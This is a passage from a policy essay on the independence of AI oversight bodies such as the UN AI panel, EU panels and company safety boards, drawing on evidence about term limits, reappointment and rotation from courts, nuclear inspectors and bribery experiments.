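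In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found no account in July of how the panel chose its topics. The report gave more room to the most advanced AI and catastrophic risks than to the harms and inequalities of existing systems, which matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known experts. They do not doubt those experts' integrity, but argue that without a record of how topics were chosen, readers cannot tell whether this emphasis reflects a considered judgement or just who was on the panel. Dignum belonged to the earlier UN body that recommended creating the panel, so she was not hostile to the idea.

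New experts might choose other topics in 2029, but readers would still not know why they chose them. Publishing the method for choosing topics would help with this sooner than changing the experts.

### The panel's staff and donors

The experts have other jobs and, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, are unpaid. They rely on a secretariat coordinated by the UN's technology envoy and his Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Oweke writes that governments had not wanted to give the secretariat to that office and preferred to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. The resolution named the wider group but did not exclude the office.

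The secretariat supports the panel without directing its scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the preliminary report. They answer to the panel on content and to the university only on administration, a useful safeguard the panel set up that gives its experts some control over the people who write for them. Nine rapporteurs from UN agencies also helped, but the report does not describe a similar arrangement for them.

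According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO reviewed the more than 2,600 candidates. All three also contribute staff to the secretariat. If they review candidates again for 2029 and current experts can apply, some agencies will be assessing people they have supported for three years. An expert who had quarrelled with the secretariat might then worry about the review.

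Under the resolution, the Secretary-General was to support the panel "within existing resources". When a journalist objected that the UN had no resources to spare, Guterres replied that he was sure the money could be found, according to a UN transcript. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth, have since contributed money or services. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel named these donors but did not publish the amounts or conditions of their contributions, or its experts' declarations of interest. They say this is not evidence of capture, but it prevents outsiders from checking for it. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

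### Five other bodies

The European Union's AI Act created two advisory bodies, a scientific panel and an advisory forum. The panel helps the European Commission's AI Office oversee general-purpose models, for example by advising on which of them pose systemic risks, according to a call for experts from the European Commission (2025). A regulation from the European Commission (2025) limits the panel to 60 experts, who should be independent of AI providers. The forum brings together industry, civil society and academics, and five European agencies and standards organisations have permanent seats on it.

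Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reviews the safety of major models and can delay their release. The committee is now part of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The fifth body is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content.

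The table lists the Trust's rules as Anthropic announced them in 2023 and the OpenAI committee's rules after the company's reorganisation in October 2025. Either company may have changed its rules since. Points marked "Unclear" are unconfirmed.

| Body | Term | Renewal | Staggering | Who appoints | Who can remove | Who pays | Own staff | Right to demand evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
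| UN scientific panel | 3 years | No rule | None | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | No rule in the resolution | UN and donors; experts unpaid | UN secretariat; three drafters answer to the panel on content | None |
| EU scientific panel | 2 years | Allowed | Unclear | European Commission | Unclear | European Commission | Commission secretariat | Can ask the Commission to demand it |
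| EU advisory forum | 2 years | Up to 4 more years | No rule; five permanent seats | European Commission | Unclear | Unclear | None under the AI Act | None |
| Anthropic's Trust | 1 year | Allowed | Unclear | Sitting trustees | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Notice of some major company decisions |
| OpenAI's committee | None announced | Not applicable | None | OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI | Company staff and outside advisers | Company briefs it on safety tests |
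| Meta's Oversight Board | 3 years | Twice | In practice, through appointments in different years | Trustees, whom Meta appoints | Trustees, for breaking the code of conduct | Meta, through a trust | Yes | Can ask Meta, which may refuse on some grounds |

None of these bodies is known to have non-renewable terms. The EU forum and the Oversight Board cap total service, but members of both can seek reappointment until they reach the cap. Nothing in the resolution prevents the UN panel from adopting single terms before 2029. If the Assembly does not decide, each expert will have to guess whether a second term is possible, and that guess may affect their behaviour as much as a rule would.

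An oversight body that is independent of companies may still depend on the institution that appoints it. According to the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the EU's scientific panel adopts its rules of procedure by simple majority, but only on a proposal by its secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement. The Commission also selects the experts and can renew their terms. The experts therefore have several reasons to stay on good terms with the Commission, even if they have little reason to please an AI company. That matters if they come to think the Commission is enforcing the law too weakly.

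### How quickly a majority can change

The terms of all 40 members of the UN panel end together, so one round of appointments in February 2029 could replace everyone. Secretary-General António Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will recommend the candidates. A newly chosen panel might also have to work as quickly as the panel did in 2026, when members had about four months between their first meeting and their first report.

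If the Assembly staggered the three-year terms, an average of 40/3, or about 13, seats would open each year. The number of annual rounds needed for a majority would be

21 ÷ (40/3) ≈ 1.6, rounded up to 2.

That is a small gain against a Secretary-General who serves for five years. Terms would have to be much longer to prevent a Secretary-General from appointing a majority in that time. With staggered ten-year terms, four seats would open each year, so a Secretary-General would fill 20 in five years, one short of a majority. One who served a second five-year term would still fill every seat. Over ten years, an expert's technical knowledge of AI could also go out of date, even as they became skilled at the panel's work.

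Anthropic's Trust had five trustees at the start, each with a one-year term. The formula for an odd number of seats gives

1 × (5 + 1)/(2 × 5) = 0.6, rounded up to 1.

The trustees elect their own successors. If a single outside body appointed them instead, the short terms would let it take over the Trust in one annual round. Self-election makes the Trust hard for the company to pack, but a group of trustees can entrench itself, as Michels saw among party leaders who nominated one another. If a simple majority is enough, three trustees who agree can keep renewing their own places and decline to renew the other two. A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. This guards against a Trust that goes badly wrong, but it means the trustees are not wholly independent of the investors whose interests they are supposed to balance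 against the public's.

### An earlier proposal for company boards

*How to design an AI ethics board*, a 2023 paper by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, discusses who should appoint the members of such a board, particularly the first ones. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI and closed it a week later, after protests against two of its members. Schuett and his co-authors suggest that a separate formation committee with enough time and expertise will often choose better than the company. They say the board should then choose its own new members, because a company that fills every vacancy can gradually change the board's direction.

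They would allow removal only by a special majority and for a serious reason, such as a conflict of interest, and never because of a member's decisions. They treat the end of a term as one of several ways to leave, alongside resignation and removal, and do not argue for single terms. Meta's Oversight Board has a similar protection against removal.

Their proposal protects a board from the company better than it prevents entrenchment, which may occur if overseers can renew one another's terms as well as choose their successors. Single terms would fit well with their design, since the board could still choose new members but everyone would have to leave. However, departing overseers could choose people who think as they do.

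Schuett and his co-authors also point out that an ethics board usually cannot force a company's directors to act. Secure tenure would let members of the ethics board speak freely, but the directors could still ignore them.

### Where the overseers get their evidence

The UN panel reviews existing research and has no right to demand company records. To study an incident such as the one at Hugging Face, it must rely largely on what those involved and outside investigators disclose. Its preliminary report warned that many safety assessments come from the developers of the systems. Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel's own claims about AI's abilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them. One of their examples is an estimate of how fast AI agents are improving at long tasks. It comes from METR, an outside evaluator, but evaluators also need developers' cooperation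 for much of their work.

The EU's scientific panel has the strongest legal route to information. It can ask the Commission to demand information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model if it shows that it needs the information for its work. The Commission can refuse, so the panel depends on the Commission's willingness to act as well as on the provider's records. The advisory forum has no such route, and some of its seats belong to the industry it advises on.

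The company bodies depend most directly on those they oversee for information. When OpenAI's committee decides whether to delay a model, it relies largely on tests and briefings from the company that wants to release it. Anthropic's trustees receive notice of certain major decisions. The directors they elect have a general right under Delaware law to inspect company records, but they need to know which records to ask for.

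Meta's Oversight Board has secure funding, its own staff and protection against dismissal over its decisions, but the company still misled it. In 2021 the board asked about cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Facebook removed them. The company, then called Facebook, replied that the programme applied to only a small number of decisions. The board learned that it covered millions of users only because an employee copied company documents and gave them to the Wall Street Journal, which reported the figure. That October, the board concluded that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming".

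## The European Court of Human Rights and single terms

In 2010, judges on the European Court of Human Rights became ineligible for a second term. The change applied immediately to sitting judges, so researchers could compare how the same people voted before and after they lost the chance of reappointment. The results are some of the best evidence about how non-renewable terms would affect an AI oversight committee.

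The Court, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that governments have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It belongs to the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. Each country has one judge. Its government nominates three candidates, and the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, elects one of them. When the Court's main panels, usually of seven judges, hear a case against a country, that country's judge takes part. Judges who disagree with a ruling can publish separate opinions, so governments can often see which side their judge took.

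### What Protocol 14 changed

Before the reform, judges served six-year terms and could stand for re-election only if their government again put them on its list of candidates. Critics thought this gave judges an incentive to avoid rulings that might endanger their re-election, according to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Reinforcement of the independence of the European Court of Human Rights* (2014).

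Protocol 14, a treaty that amended the Convention, replaced these terms with a single term of nine years. Governments adopted it in May 2004, mainly because the Court was overwhelmed. The Court received about 39,000 new applications in 2003 and had about 65,000 pending at the end of that year. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to Protocol No. 14* (2004) justifies the new terms in one sentence, as a way to reinforce the judges' "independence and impartiality". The protocol came into force on 1 June 2010.

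The drafters wrote more about continuity. Under the old calendar, large groups of judges came up for election every three years. If nobody could be re-elected, a large part of the Court would have left at once on each of those dates. The protocol therefore gives every new judge a full nine years, even one who replaces a judge who left early, and the drafters expected this to spread out the judges' starting dates over time. To break up the existing groups, they also extended sitting judges' terms by an amount that depended on whether the judge was in a first term.

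This method suits a court on which each government nominates candidates for only one seat. In the cooperative, the board fills all nine seats, and the board could benefit if several end dates came to fall in the same year. A fixed calendar would prevent that, but anyone replacing an overseer who resigned would serve only the rest of the term. The Court used to work this way, and the Council of Europe objected that some judges had been elected for very short periods.

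A later proposal would have lengthened the single term to twelve years. The Council of Europe's *Issues relating to judges of the European Court of Human Rights* (2024) records that a committee of government experts rejected the proposal in 2023, finding no sufficiently convincing reason for a change.

### Judges' votes before the reform

In 2008, the political scientist Erik Voeten published *The Impartiality of International Judges*, a study of the Court. He used new data on dissents, which show how judges disagreed on the same case. If a country's own judge sides with its government more often than the other judges do, that may be a sign of bias.

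Voeten found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own governments. He found no evidence that judges systematically voted along cultural or geopolitical lines. Their differing views about how far the Court should defer to governments explained more of their votes. Judges from formerly socialist countries were more likely to find violations by their own governments, the opposite of what national loyalty alone would predict.

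The finding about careers does not settle whether single terms would help. A national judge may vote differently from the others for innocent reasons, such as understanding the country's laws better. Governments may also nominate people who already agree with them, and these judges would vote for the government even if they could not be reappointed.

### The same judges after 2010

The reform made it possible to separate the two explanations. Suppose a country's judge sides with its government in 60% of split cases before the reform and 50% after it, while the other judges do so in 40% before and 42% after. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, so the estimated effect of the reform is a drop of 12 points. Knowledge of national law cannot explain the drop unless that knowledge changed at the same time. If the same judge served throughout, a change in whom governments nominate cannot explain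 it either.

In *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*, Stiansen studied judges who were serving when the rules changed. They became significantly less likely to side with the country that had nominated them once it was clear they could not be reappointed. The version he published in 2021 reached the same conclusion as his preliminary results. This is stronger evidence than Voeten's about the effect of reappointment because it comes from a change in the rules rather than from differences between judges.

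Other parts of Protocol 14 complicate the comparison. It let single judges reject hopeless applications and let panels of three decide routine cases, so the larger panels heard a different mix of cases after 2010. Comparing judges within the same case removes much of this problem, though a national judge might still behave differently in harder cases.

In *Judicial independence and impartiality*, Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023) looked at what judges wrote as well as how they voted. After the reform, judges wrote more separate opinions. More of these criticised the country that had appointed the judge, and fewer defended it. Judges with non-renewable terms were also more likely to describe a violation as part of a wider problem and to advise their countries on how to fix it.

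A critical opinion is not necessarily impartial, since an independent judge should sometimes rule for the government. The new terms were also three years longer than the old ones, and judges may grow more confident about writing separately with more time in office. But the opinions and the votes changed in the same direction, as one would expect if the hope of reappointment had been holding some judges back.

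How much this changed the Court's rulings depends on the national judge's influence. That judge has one vote in seven, which decides the result only if the other six are evenly divided, but may have more influence in discussion because colleagues often know less about the country's law. Similarly, an overseer who understood the cooperative's assistant much better than the other eight might have more influence in discussion than through one vote.

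Single terms also do nothing about pressure on the Court as a whole. *Backlash and Judicial Restraint* examined the Court's rulings until 2019 and found that it issued fewer judgments against established democracies that had criticised it at conferences on its reform. The paper also found some evidence that governments had begun to appoint more deferential judges. The UN's AI panel is open to similar pressure because governments can close it.

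### Reappointment in US state courts

Most US states give their supreme court judges renewable terms. Voters decide on renewal in some states, and the governor or legislature decides in others. Shepherd (2009), in *The Influence of Retention Politics on Judges' Voting*, compared state supreme court judges' decisions from 1995 to 1998 by the politics of whoever would decide on their renewal. Judges whose renewal depended on Republicans tended to rule in line with standard Republican policy, while those who depended on Democrats ruled more liberally. The association was strongest for judges who had to run for re-election under a party label.

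Republican voters may choose conservative judges in the first place, so *The Influence of Retention Politics on Judges' Voting* also compares conservative judges whose retention depends on different parties' supporters. Because measures of judges' underlying views are imperfect, this comparison cannot rule out selection as well as Stiansen's can.

The incentive remains when officials, rather than voters, decide on reappointment. In a companion article covering virtually all state supreme court decisions from the same four years, Shepherd (2009) found that judges who needed reappointment by a governor or legislature favoured litigants from those branches in many types of case. Gray, in *Retention Politics in State Supreme Courts*, likewise argues that the main effect of renewable terms is to make judges act strategically toward whoever decides whether they stay. In the cooperative, that would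 be the board, whose managers have the most to gain from a flattering summary.

Judges mostly deny that this happens. Ann Timmer, a justice of Arizona's supreme court, interviewed 37 serving state justices, about a tenth of the total, and they rarely said that the pressure affected results (Judicature, 2019). Judges have an obvious reason to deny it, and they may not notice a small influence on their own votes. Still, their denials suggest that few consciously trade decisions for another term. Overseers who had come to favour the board might also sincerely deny it.

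### Independence, accountability and published votes

Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack, who interviewed judges and studied four international tribunals, argue that an international court can fully achieve at most two of three values. Independence means that judges can decide cases on the facts and the law. Accountability means that someone can check the judges' power, chiefly by deciding whether to reappoint them. Transparency means that outsiders can see how each judge voted. If governments can see a judge's votes and also deny that judge a second term, the judge has a reason to please them. Hiding the votes or abolishing the second term removes that reason.

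| Court | Can judges be reappointed? | Can outsiders see individual votes? | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights before 2010 | Yes | Yes | Independence |
| Court of Justice of the European Union | Yes | No | Transparency |
| European Court of Human Rights since 2010 | No | Yes | Accountability |

The EU court, which interprets EU law, keeps its judges' individual votes secret. *Shaping the Bench* used data on every potential reappointment there and found that governments still chose whom to keep partly by ideology. They may have learned about a judge's views in other ways, for example from the judgments that the judge had drafted. Secrecy therefore makes the court less transparent without fully protecting its judges' independence.

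Secrecy would protect the cooperative's nine overseers even less. If the committee published only its vote totals, a unanimous vote would still reveal how everyone voted. After a vote of 7 to 2 against the managers' preferred wording, the board would know there was a 78% chance that any particular overseer had voted against that wording, before considering anything else it knew about that person. If engineers attend the meetings, they can tell the board how each overseer voted, which would leave the cooperative's members as the only people who didn't know.

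Publishing the votes and barring reappointment would suit such a committee better. This would sacrifice less accountability than the trilemma suggests, because reappointment is only one way to hold overseers to account. The committee could publish its reasons along with its votes, and the cooperative could remove an overseer for proven misconduct. Both measures would still work in an overseer's last year, when the prospect of reappointment no longer matters to someone who plans to leave.

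Members can read a published vote, but so can a company that might later hire the overseer. An overseer who hopes to work for the company that supplies the assistant may vote in its favor to improve their chances of being hired.

### Jobs after office

Judges who leave the Court before retirement age need other work, and their governments control much of it. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe traced 30 recently retired judges, all from different countries. Ten became national judges or ombudspersons, and eight served in their national administrations, some of whom later became members of parliament or ministers. Six joined other international courts or tribunals, three took posts in international organisations, and at least four worked as academics. A few judges appear in more than one group.

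The report also describes former judges who had trouble finding work, in some cases allegedly because governments thought their rulings "insufficiently patriotic". It does not identify them or establish how many there were. Even a few known cases could influence serving judges without their being threatened themselves. The Assembly's *Resolution 2009 (2014)* concluded that the single term might not have completely ended governments' leverage.

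Before presenting his results, Stiansen also noted that governments could reward loyal judges with other prestigious offices. Judges still became less favourable to their governments, so those rewards evidently did not fully replace reappointment. A second term was a specific reward that the government had to decide on by a known date, whereas a job in public service years later is less definite, and the people who could offer it may have left office by then.

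Evidence about reprisals is still limited. During the review that led to the 2023 decision on terms, a Council of Europe drafting group admitted that it lacked information about their scale. Twenty former judges later responded to the review. The final report called threats and reprisals a serious concern and found that a number of countries still gave former judges little help in regaining their old posts or pension rights.

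One remedy is to guarantee people a job to return to. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe found that in twelve countries judges could apparently suspend their previous positions and return to them later, and that in three more they could do so in practice. This works for a professor or a national judge but is harder to arrange for a lawyer in private practice. The European Court of Human Rights (2017) has also raised the idea of paying judges a transitional allowance for a time after they leave.

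Another remedy is to choose people who will not need another job. Judges once had to retire at 70. A later treaty, Protocol 15, instead requires candidates to be under 65 when nominated, so they can serve until about 74. The Assembly's rapporteur, Boriss Cilevičs, opposed adding a minimum age, noting that in several formerly communist countries, younger candidates might have the most relevant education and experience. This objection is even stronger for AI, where a committee of people near retirement could lack recent technical knowledge.

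Cooling-off rules bar people who leave an office from certain jobs for a set period, rather than guaranteeing them a job. Such a rule would be hard on a Strasbourg judge, whose most likely next employer is often the state. It would fit an AI oversight committee better if it covered only the company, its suppliers and its main investors. But many AI specialists work for a handful of companies, and some good candidates would refuse a post that closed off those jobs for two years.

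Paying former overseers during the ban would make the rule easier to accept, and the cost would depend on how long terms last. If a committee has n seats, terms last T years and the ban lasts C years, about C × n/T former overseers are under the ban at any time. For the cooperative's nine seats and a two-year ban, that is two people if terms last nine years and six if they last three. The ban would delay a reward from the company, not prevent it, though an overseer would have to trust the company to remember a favour for two years.

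The Court has applied a similar limit to some of its staff. Many of its assistant lawyers work on contracts limited to four years, whatever their performance. The policy is meant to spread knowledge of the Convention when the lawyers return home. Cilevičs objected that the Court had to keep training new lawyers while it faced a large backlog, and that those in their last year might be thinking about a future employer's interests. Short single terms for the cooperative's engineers would create the same temptation.

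### Less reason to perform

Someone who cannot be reappointed also has less to lose by doing the job badly. The best-known evidence comes from Brazil, where mayors can serve only two consecutive four-year terms. The federal government audited how municipalities chosen by lottery had spent federal money. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used the audit reports to compare mayors who could still seek re-election with those who could not.

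Mayors who could be re-elected misappropriated 27% less money than those who could not. Because audits were assigned by lottery, mayors could not arrange to avoid them, but the lottery did not decide who was in a second term. Second-term mayors had more experience and had already won over the voters once, so Ferraz and Finan also made comparisons designed to separate the effect of the re-election incentive from differences in experience and ability.

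The difference was larger where people had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish corruption. This suggests that other checks can partly substitute for re-election. A committee that bars reappointment therefore has a greater need for open records and a workable procedure for removing members who abuse their position.

Mayors are an imperfect comparison for overseers. They control budgets and contracts, so they have far more to steal. An overseer is more likely to neglect the work, for example by approving a quarterly sample of summaries without reading it. Voters decide whether a mayor gets another term, and they have good reason to remove one who steals their money. A board that appoints overseers may prefer the ones who ask the fewest questions, in which case the hope of another term encourages neglect.

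The Strasbourg judges did not obviously work less hard after 2010. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy found that they wrote more separate opinions, which are optional and take extra work. But these opinions are also the most visible part of the job and could help a judge find their next position, so they are weak evidence of effort on routine cases.

Single terms also prevent whoever appoints members from keeping those who have done the job well. At the EU court, judges choose colleagues for some influential positions, and governments use those choices to judge who performs well. *Shaping the Bench* found that this process favoured the reappointment of effective judges, and so disputed the belief that renewable terms weaken independence. The argument depends on governments wanting an effective court. A company that wanted its product released quickly might use the same information to identify and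 replace effective overseers.

Instead of relying on the board, the cooperative could let its 300,000 members vote on whether to keep each overseer. The overseers would then be in a position closer to that of Brazilian mayors, because the members voting on them are harmed when a summary is misleading. But most members would learn about the overseers' record from the assistant, so the engineers who maintain it could influence which overseers kept their seats.

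## US nuclear plant inspectors and experiments on rotation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, stations some of its inspectors at the plants full-time. These resident inspectors live nearby and deal with the same managers and operators every week. To keep them from growing too close to the staff, the NRC limits how long each inspector can stay at one plant. Inspectors whose time is up can move to another plant or an NRC office, whereas judges who leave the Strasbourg court have to find other work.

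The closest equivalent in the cooperative would be an analyst who worked for the oversight committee but sat among the engineers. That analyst would learn things that nine overseers could not learn at a quarterly meeting, but spending years alongside the engineers could make the analyst less independent of them.

The NRC has 119 resident inspectors, about 4% of its staff, at 57 locations, according to its *Benchmarking*, which compares the programme with those of other agencies. The NRC plans to keep at least two inspectors at every power reactor site. The inspectors watch work in progress, check the company's account of its own performance and respond to incidents, with support from specialists in regional offices.

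### From three years to ten

The programme began in 1978 with 20 inspectors. Congress worried that inspectors might lose their objectivity through frequent contact with plant staff, and in 1980 the NRC reported that it was limiting stays to three years. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) describes how the limit then changed, often because the agency had trouble finding or paying for inspectors.

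In 1981, when high inflation and mortgage rates made moving expensive, the NRC extended the limit to five years and raised inspectors' pay. Two years later it estimated that relocating cost an inspector about $7,700 on average. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, argued against making every inspector move within a set time, though it agreed that managers should be able to relocate individuals when that was in the NRC's interest. It found that inspectors typically took one to two years to get to know a plant fully, which left them little time to work at full proficiency before moving. It also expected the moves to drive experienced people out. The Commission agreed, and in January 1984 it dropped the fixed limit.

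NRC managers brought back the five-year limit in 1988 to protect objectivity, get a "fresh and vigorous look" at each plant, and return experienced inspectors to the agency's offices. The seven-year limit began as a budget cut. In August 1997 the Commission approved suspending the five-year moves for two years to save $1.75 million and test longer stays. Seven years remained the general limit until 2025.

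On 21 May 2025, NRC staff recommended a ten-year limit on inspectors' time in a post (SECY-25-0042, listed in *Commission Papers (SECY) for 2025*, 2025). The Commission approved the limit on 16 September to address "continued difficulty in staffing" the posts (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2025). Hanson (2025) explained in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that the posts were hard to fill because inspectors had to move at least every seven years.

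The table roughly estimates how each limit affected experience. It uses the earlier formula, (T − L)/T, with the audit office's upper estimate of learning time, two years. The formula assumes that everyone stays until the limit and that arrivals are evenly spread.

| Period | Limit at one plant | Main reason for the rule | Inspectors past the learning period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 1981 | 3 years | Objectivity | 33% |
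| 1981–1984 | 5 years | Recruitment and moving costs | 60% |
| 1984–1988 | None | Loss of experience | Not applicable |
| 1988–1997 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look | 60% |
| 1997–2025 | 7 years | Saving on moves | 71% |
| Since September 2025 | 10 years | Unfilled posts | 80% |

Each extension adds less experience than the one before. Going from three years to five raises the experienced share by 27 percentage points, but going from seven to ten raises it by only 9.

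Many inspectors left well before the limit. If everyone had stayed for five years, the average inspector in 1997 would have been at the same plant for about two and a half years. Callan reported an average of 2.13 years for senior residents and only 1.36 for the others, so the latter were typically still learning about their plants. In the 1997 fiscal year, 39 people left the programme, or 22% of the total. Seventeen of them left the NRC, only one by retiring. Inspectors were resigning, being promoted or transferring sooner than the rule required, although the prospect of a compulsory move may have prompted some of them to leave early.

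Under the 2025 decision, inspectors who finish a tour can also normally work from home full-time for up to three years, so they don't have to move as soon as they stop inspecting a plant. Overseers or engineers at the cooperative could change posts without moving. The NRC's main reason for lengthening stays therefore applies only weakly to an AI committee, but the audit office's concern about learning time applies fully.

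### Exceptions to the limit

In 2024 the NRC introduced a process that let managers sometimes waive the seven-year limit on inspectors' stays, but another of its manuals still set a strict seven-year maximum. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) describes the office's investigation, which found that such inconsistent guidance could damage confidence in the regulator and contribute to the appearance of a conflict of interest among inspectors at the plants.

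The NRC removed the inconsistency by deleting the strict limit and keeping the version that allows exceptions. The ten-year limit has exceptions too.

An exception to a term limit resembles a reappointment, because the person who wants to stay depends on whoever can allow it. NRC managers, not the company that runs the plant, decide whether an inspector can stay longer, so the inspector has no direct reason to please the company. But if the cooperative's board could extend a nine-year term in special cases, an overseer nearing the end of a term would have the same reason to please the board as one seeking a second term.

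### Other agencies' inspectors

The NRC staff looked for similar limits elsewhere and found little concern about objectivity. The Department of Energy has no limit for its facility representatives, most of whom stay at one site for their whole careers. The Department of Agriculture has none for its more than 6,500 food inspectors, though most move to other posts after four years. The Naval Criminal Investigative Service limits tours, generally to between two and four years, but it does this to fill unpopular overseas posts.

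The closest comparison is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small federal agency that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. It has two resident inspectors at each of five sites. Its guidance used to call for inspectors to stay three to five years, though the board did not strictly enforce this. In 2022 the board dropped the limit because it decided that keeping the posts filled mattered more than any risk to their objectivity.

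These comparisons show what the agencies believe, but they don't show whether long stays affect inspectors' judgement. The Department of Energy also mostly oversees contractors at facilities it owns, while the NRC oversees private companies. Even without a limit, the department has struggled to fill its posts and has had to hire contractors for some of the work, so a longer limit may help NRC recruitment less than the Commission hopes.

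### How the NRC checks objectivity

NRC staff concluded in 2025 that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity from longer stays, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. One safeguard is a yearly site visit by a line manager to review each inspector's objectivity and performance (NRC, 2023). Another safeguard, a measure called "objectivity through diverse experience", tracks whether resident inspectors get experience beyond their own plant. A post automatically meets this measure in any year when a new inspector arrives.

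These measures record whether the reviews and other activities took place. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Overview and Report* for 2023 rated both green, the top rating. In 2025 the measure of diverse experience turned red. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, attributed this to that year's government shutdown and expected the measure to return to green in 2026. A green rating would not show that inspectors were objective, and the shutdown presumably did not make them less so.

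There is no direct evidence here of how inspectors' objectivity changes the longer they stay at a plant. Callan wrote that the five-year limit "appears to have contributed" to objectivity, but gave no measurements. The Commission has since asked for regular data on inspectors' experience, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Demographics*. The Commission also ordered a review of the 2025 changes, limited to their effect on recruitment and retention.

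The NRC could use its inspection reports to compare how many problems resident inspectors report in each year of their stay with how many visiting specialists find at the same plant. If the residents' number fell over time but the specialists' did not, familiarity would be a plausible cause. The reports would first need more consistent detail, because the Inspector General found that some listed the documents behind their findings more fully than others.

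### Visits to other sites and handovers

In June 2026 the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) raised the term limit for resident inspectors at certain nuclear fuel plants from seven years to ten as well. It also requires each resident to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. This lets inspectors compare their own plant with another. An inspector who has come to accept slow repairs as normal, for example, may see that another plant fixes the same faults in days.

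An incoming inspector normally overlaps with the departing one for about three months, though this will not always be possible because some people leave suddenly. Three months is also only an eighth to a quarter of the learning time the audit office estimated for reactor inspectors. During the overlap, the newcomer can learn where to find records and which equipment has a history of trouble, but may also learn to ignore what the departing inspector ignored. The cooperative could reduce this risk by asking each new overseer to review a sample of summaries alone before hearing the old overseer's opinion of the assistant.

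The fuel-plant rules also prevent some ways around the ten-year limit. A promotion from resident to senior resident does not restart the count, and inspectors should not normally return to the same plant, even after working elsewhere. Inspectors also should not have to move again within four years without special approval, so managers cannot easily use rotation to remove someone who causes trouble. A committee that rotates its analysts needs similar protection, or a board could rotate out the analyst who found the slanted summary.

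### Bribery with fixed and changing partners

Laboratory experiments can test rotation more directly, because the experimenter can change who meets whom and keep everything else the same. In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation in posts vulnerable to corruption. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea with students at the University of Bonn. Half played firms and half played officials, and their instructions never mentioned bribery.

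In each of 30 rounds, a firm could pay a fee of two talers, the experiment's currency, to offer its official between one and nine talers. An official who accepted received three times the amount offered. Both players then faced a 0.3% chance of being disqualified and losing their earnings from the game, which represented the risk of discovery.

The official then chose between two options, whether or not there had been a bribe. The honest option gave the firm and the official 36 talers each. The harmful one gave the firm 56 and the official 30, but took three talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Before any bribe, it raised the pair's combined earnings by 14 talers and cost the others 48.

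An official has more reason to return the favour for a bribe when she will deal with the same firm again. If she accepts a bribe of six talers and returns the favour, she and the firm both end up with 48 talers. If she takes the money and chooses the honest option, she gets 54, so she gains six talers by cheating a firm she will never knowingly meet again. If she has a fixed partner, though, the firm may respond by never bribing her again. She would then earn 36 talers in each later round instead of 48, losing 12 in the next round alone.

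Abbink paired players at random in each round and compared them with players who had kept the same partner throughout an earlier experiment.

| Result per round | Fixed partners | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Harmful decisions | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Average earnings of all players | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers |

Changing partners reduced the average bribe by 44% and harmful decisions by 67%. Officials did fewer favours partly because firms offered them less and partly because they were less likely to return a favour after an offer. The journal version, Abbink's *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, reached the same conclusion in 2004.

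Rotation did not end bribery, however. In about a third of rounds, firms still offered money to people they could not identify and had no particular reason to trust. Some players evidently returned favours without expecting anything later.

Later experiments support the finding about officials more consistently than the one about firms. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that when partners changed, officials in both countries were less likely to return a favour and more likely to take a bribe and do nothing for it. German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes.

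Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning any bribe they accepted. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, probably because firms no longer had to worry that an official would cheat them. Rotation still reduced the share of bribes that officials accepted and the number of harmful decisions. Similarly, a maintainer at the cooperative might not need to trust an overseer who could deliver a favour on the spot, for example by deleting a critical paragraph from a report while the maintainer watched.

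The experiments leave out many of the drawbacks of rotation. As Abbink notes, his officials had no job to learn, while real organisations would have to pay for training and absorb the mistakes of unfamiliar staff. His players also changed partners every round, which no regulator could do. Whether an inspector stays at a plant for seven years or ten, the relationship is closer to that of the fixed pairs. The results therefore support breaking up lasting relationships, but they can't show whether the NRC's extra three years will do any harm.

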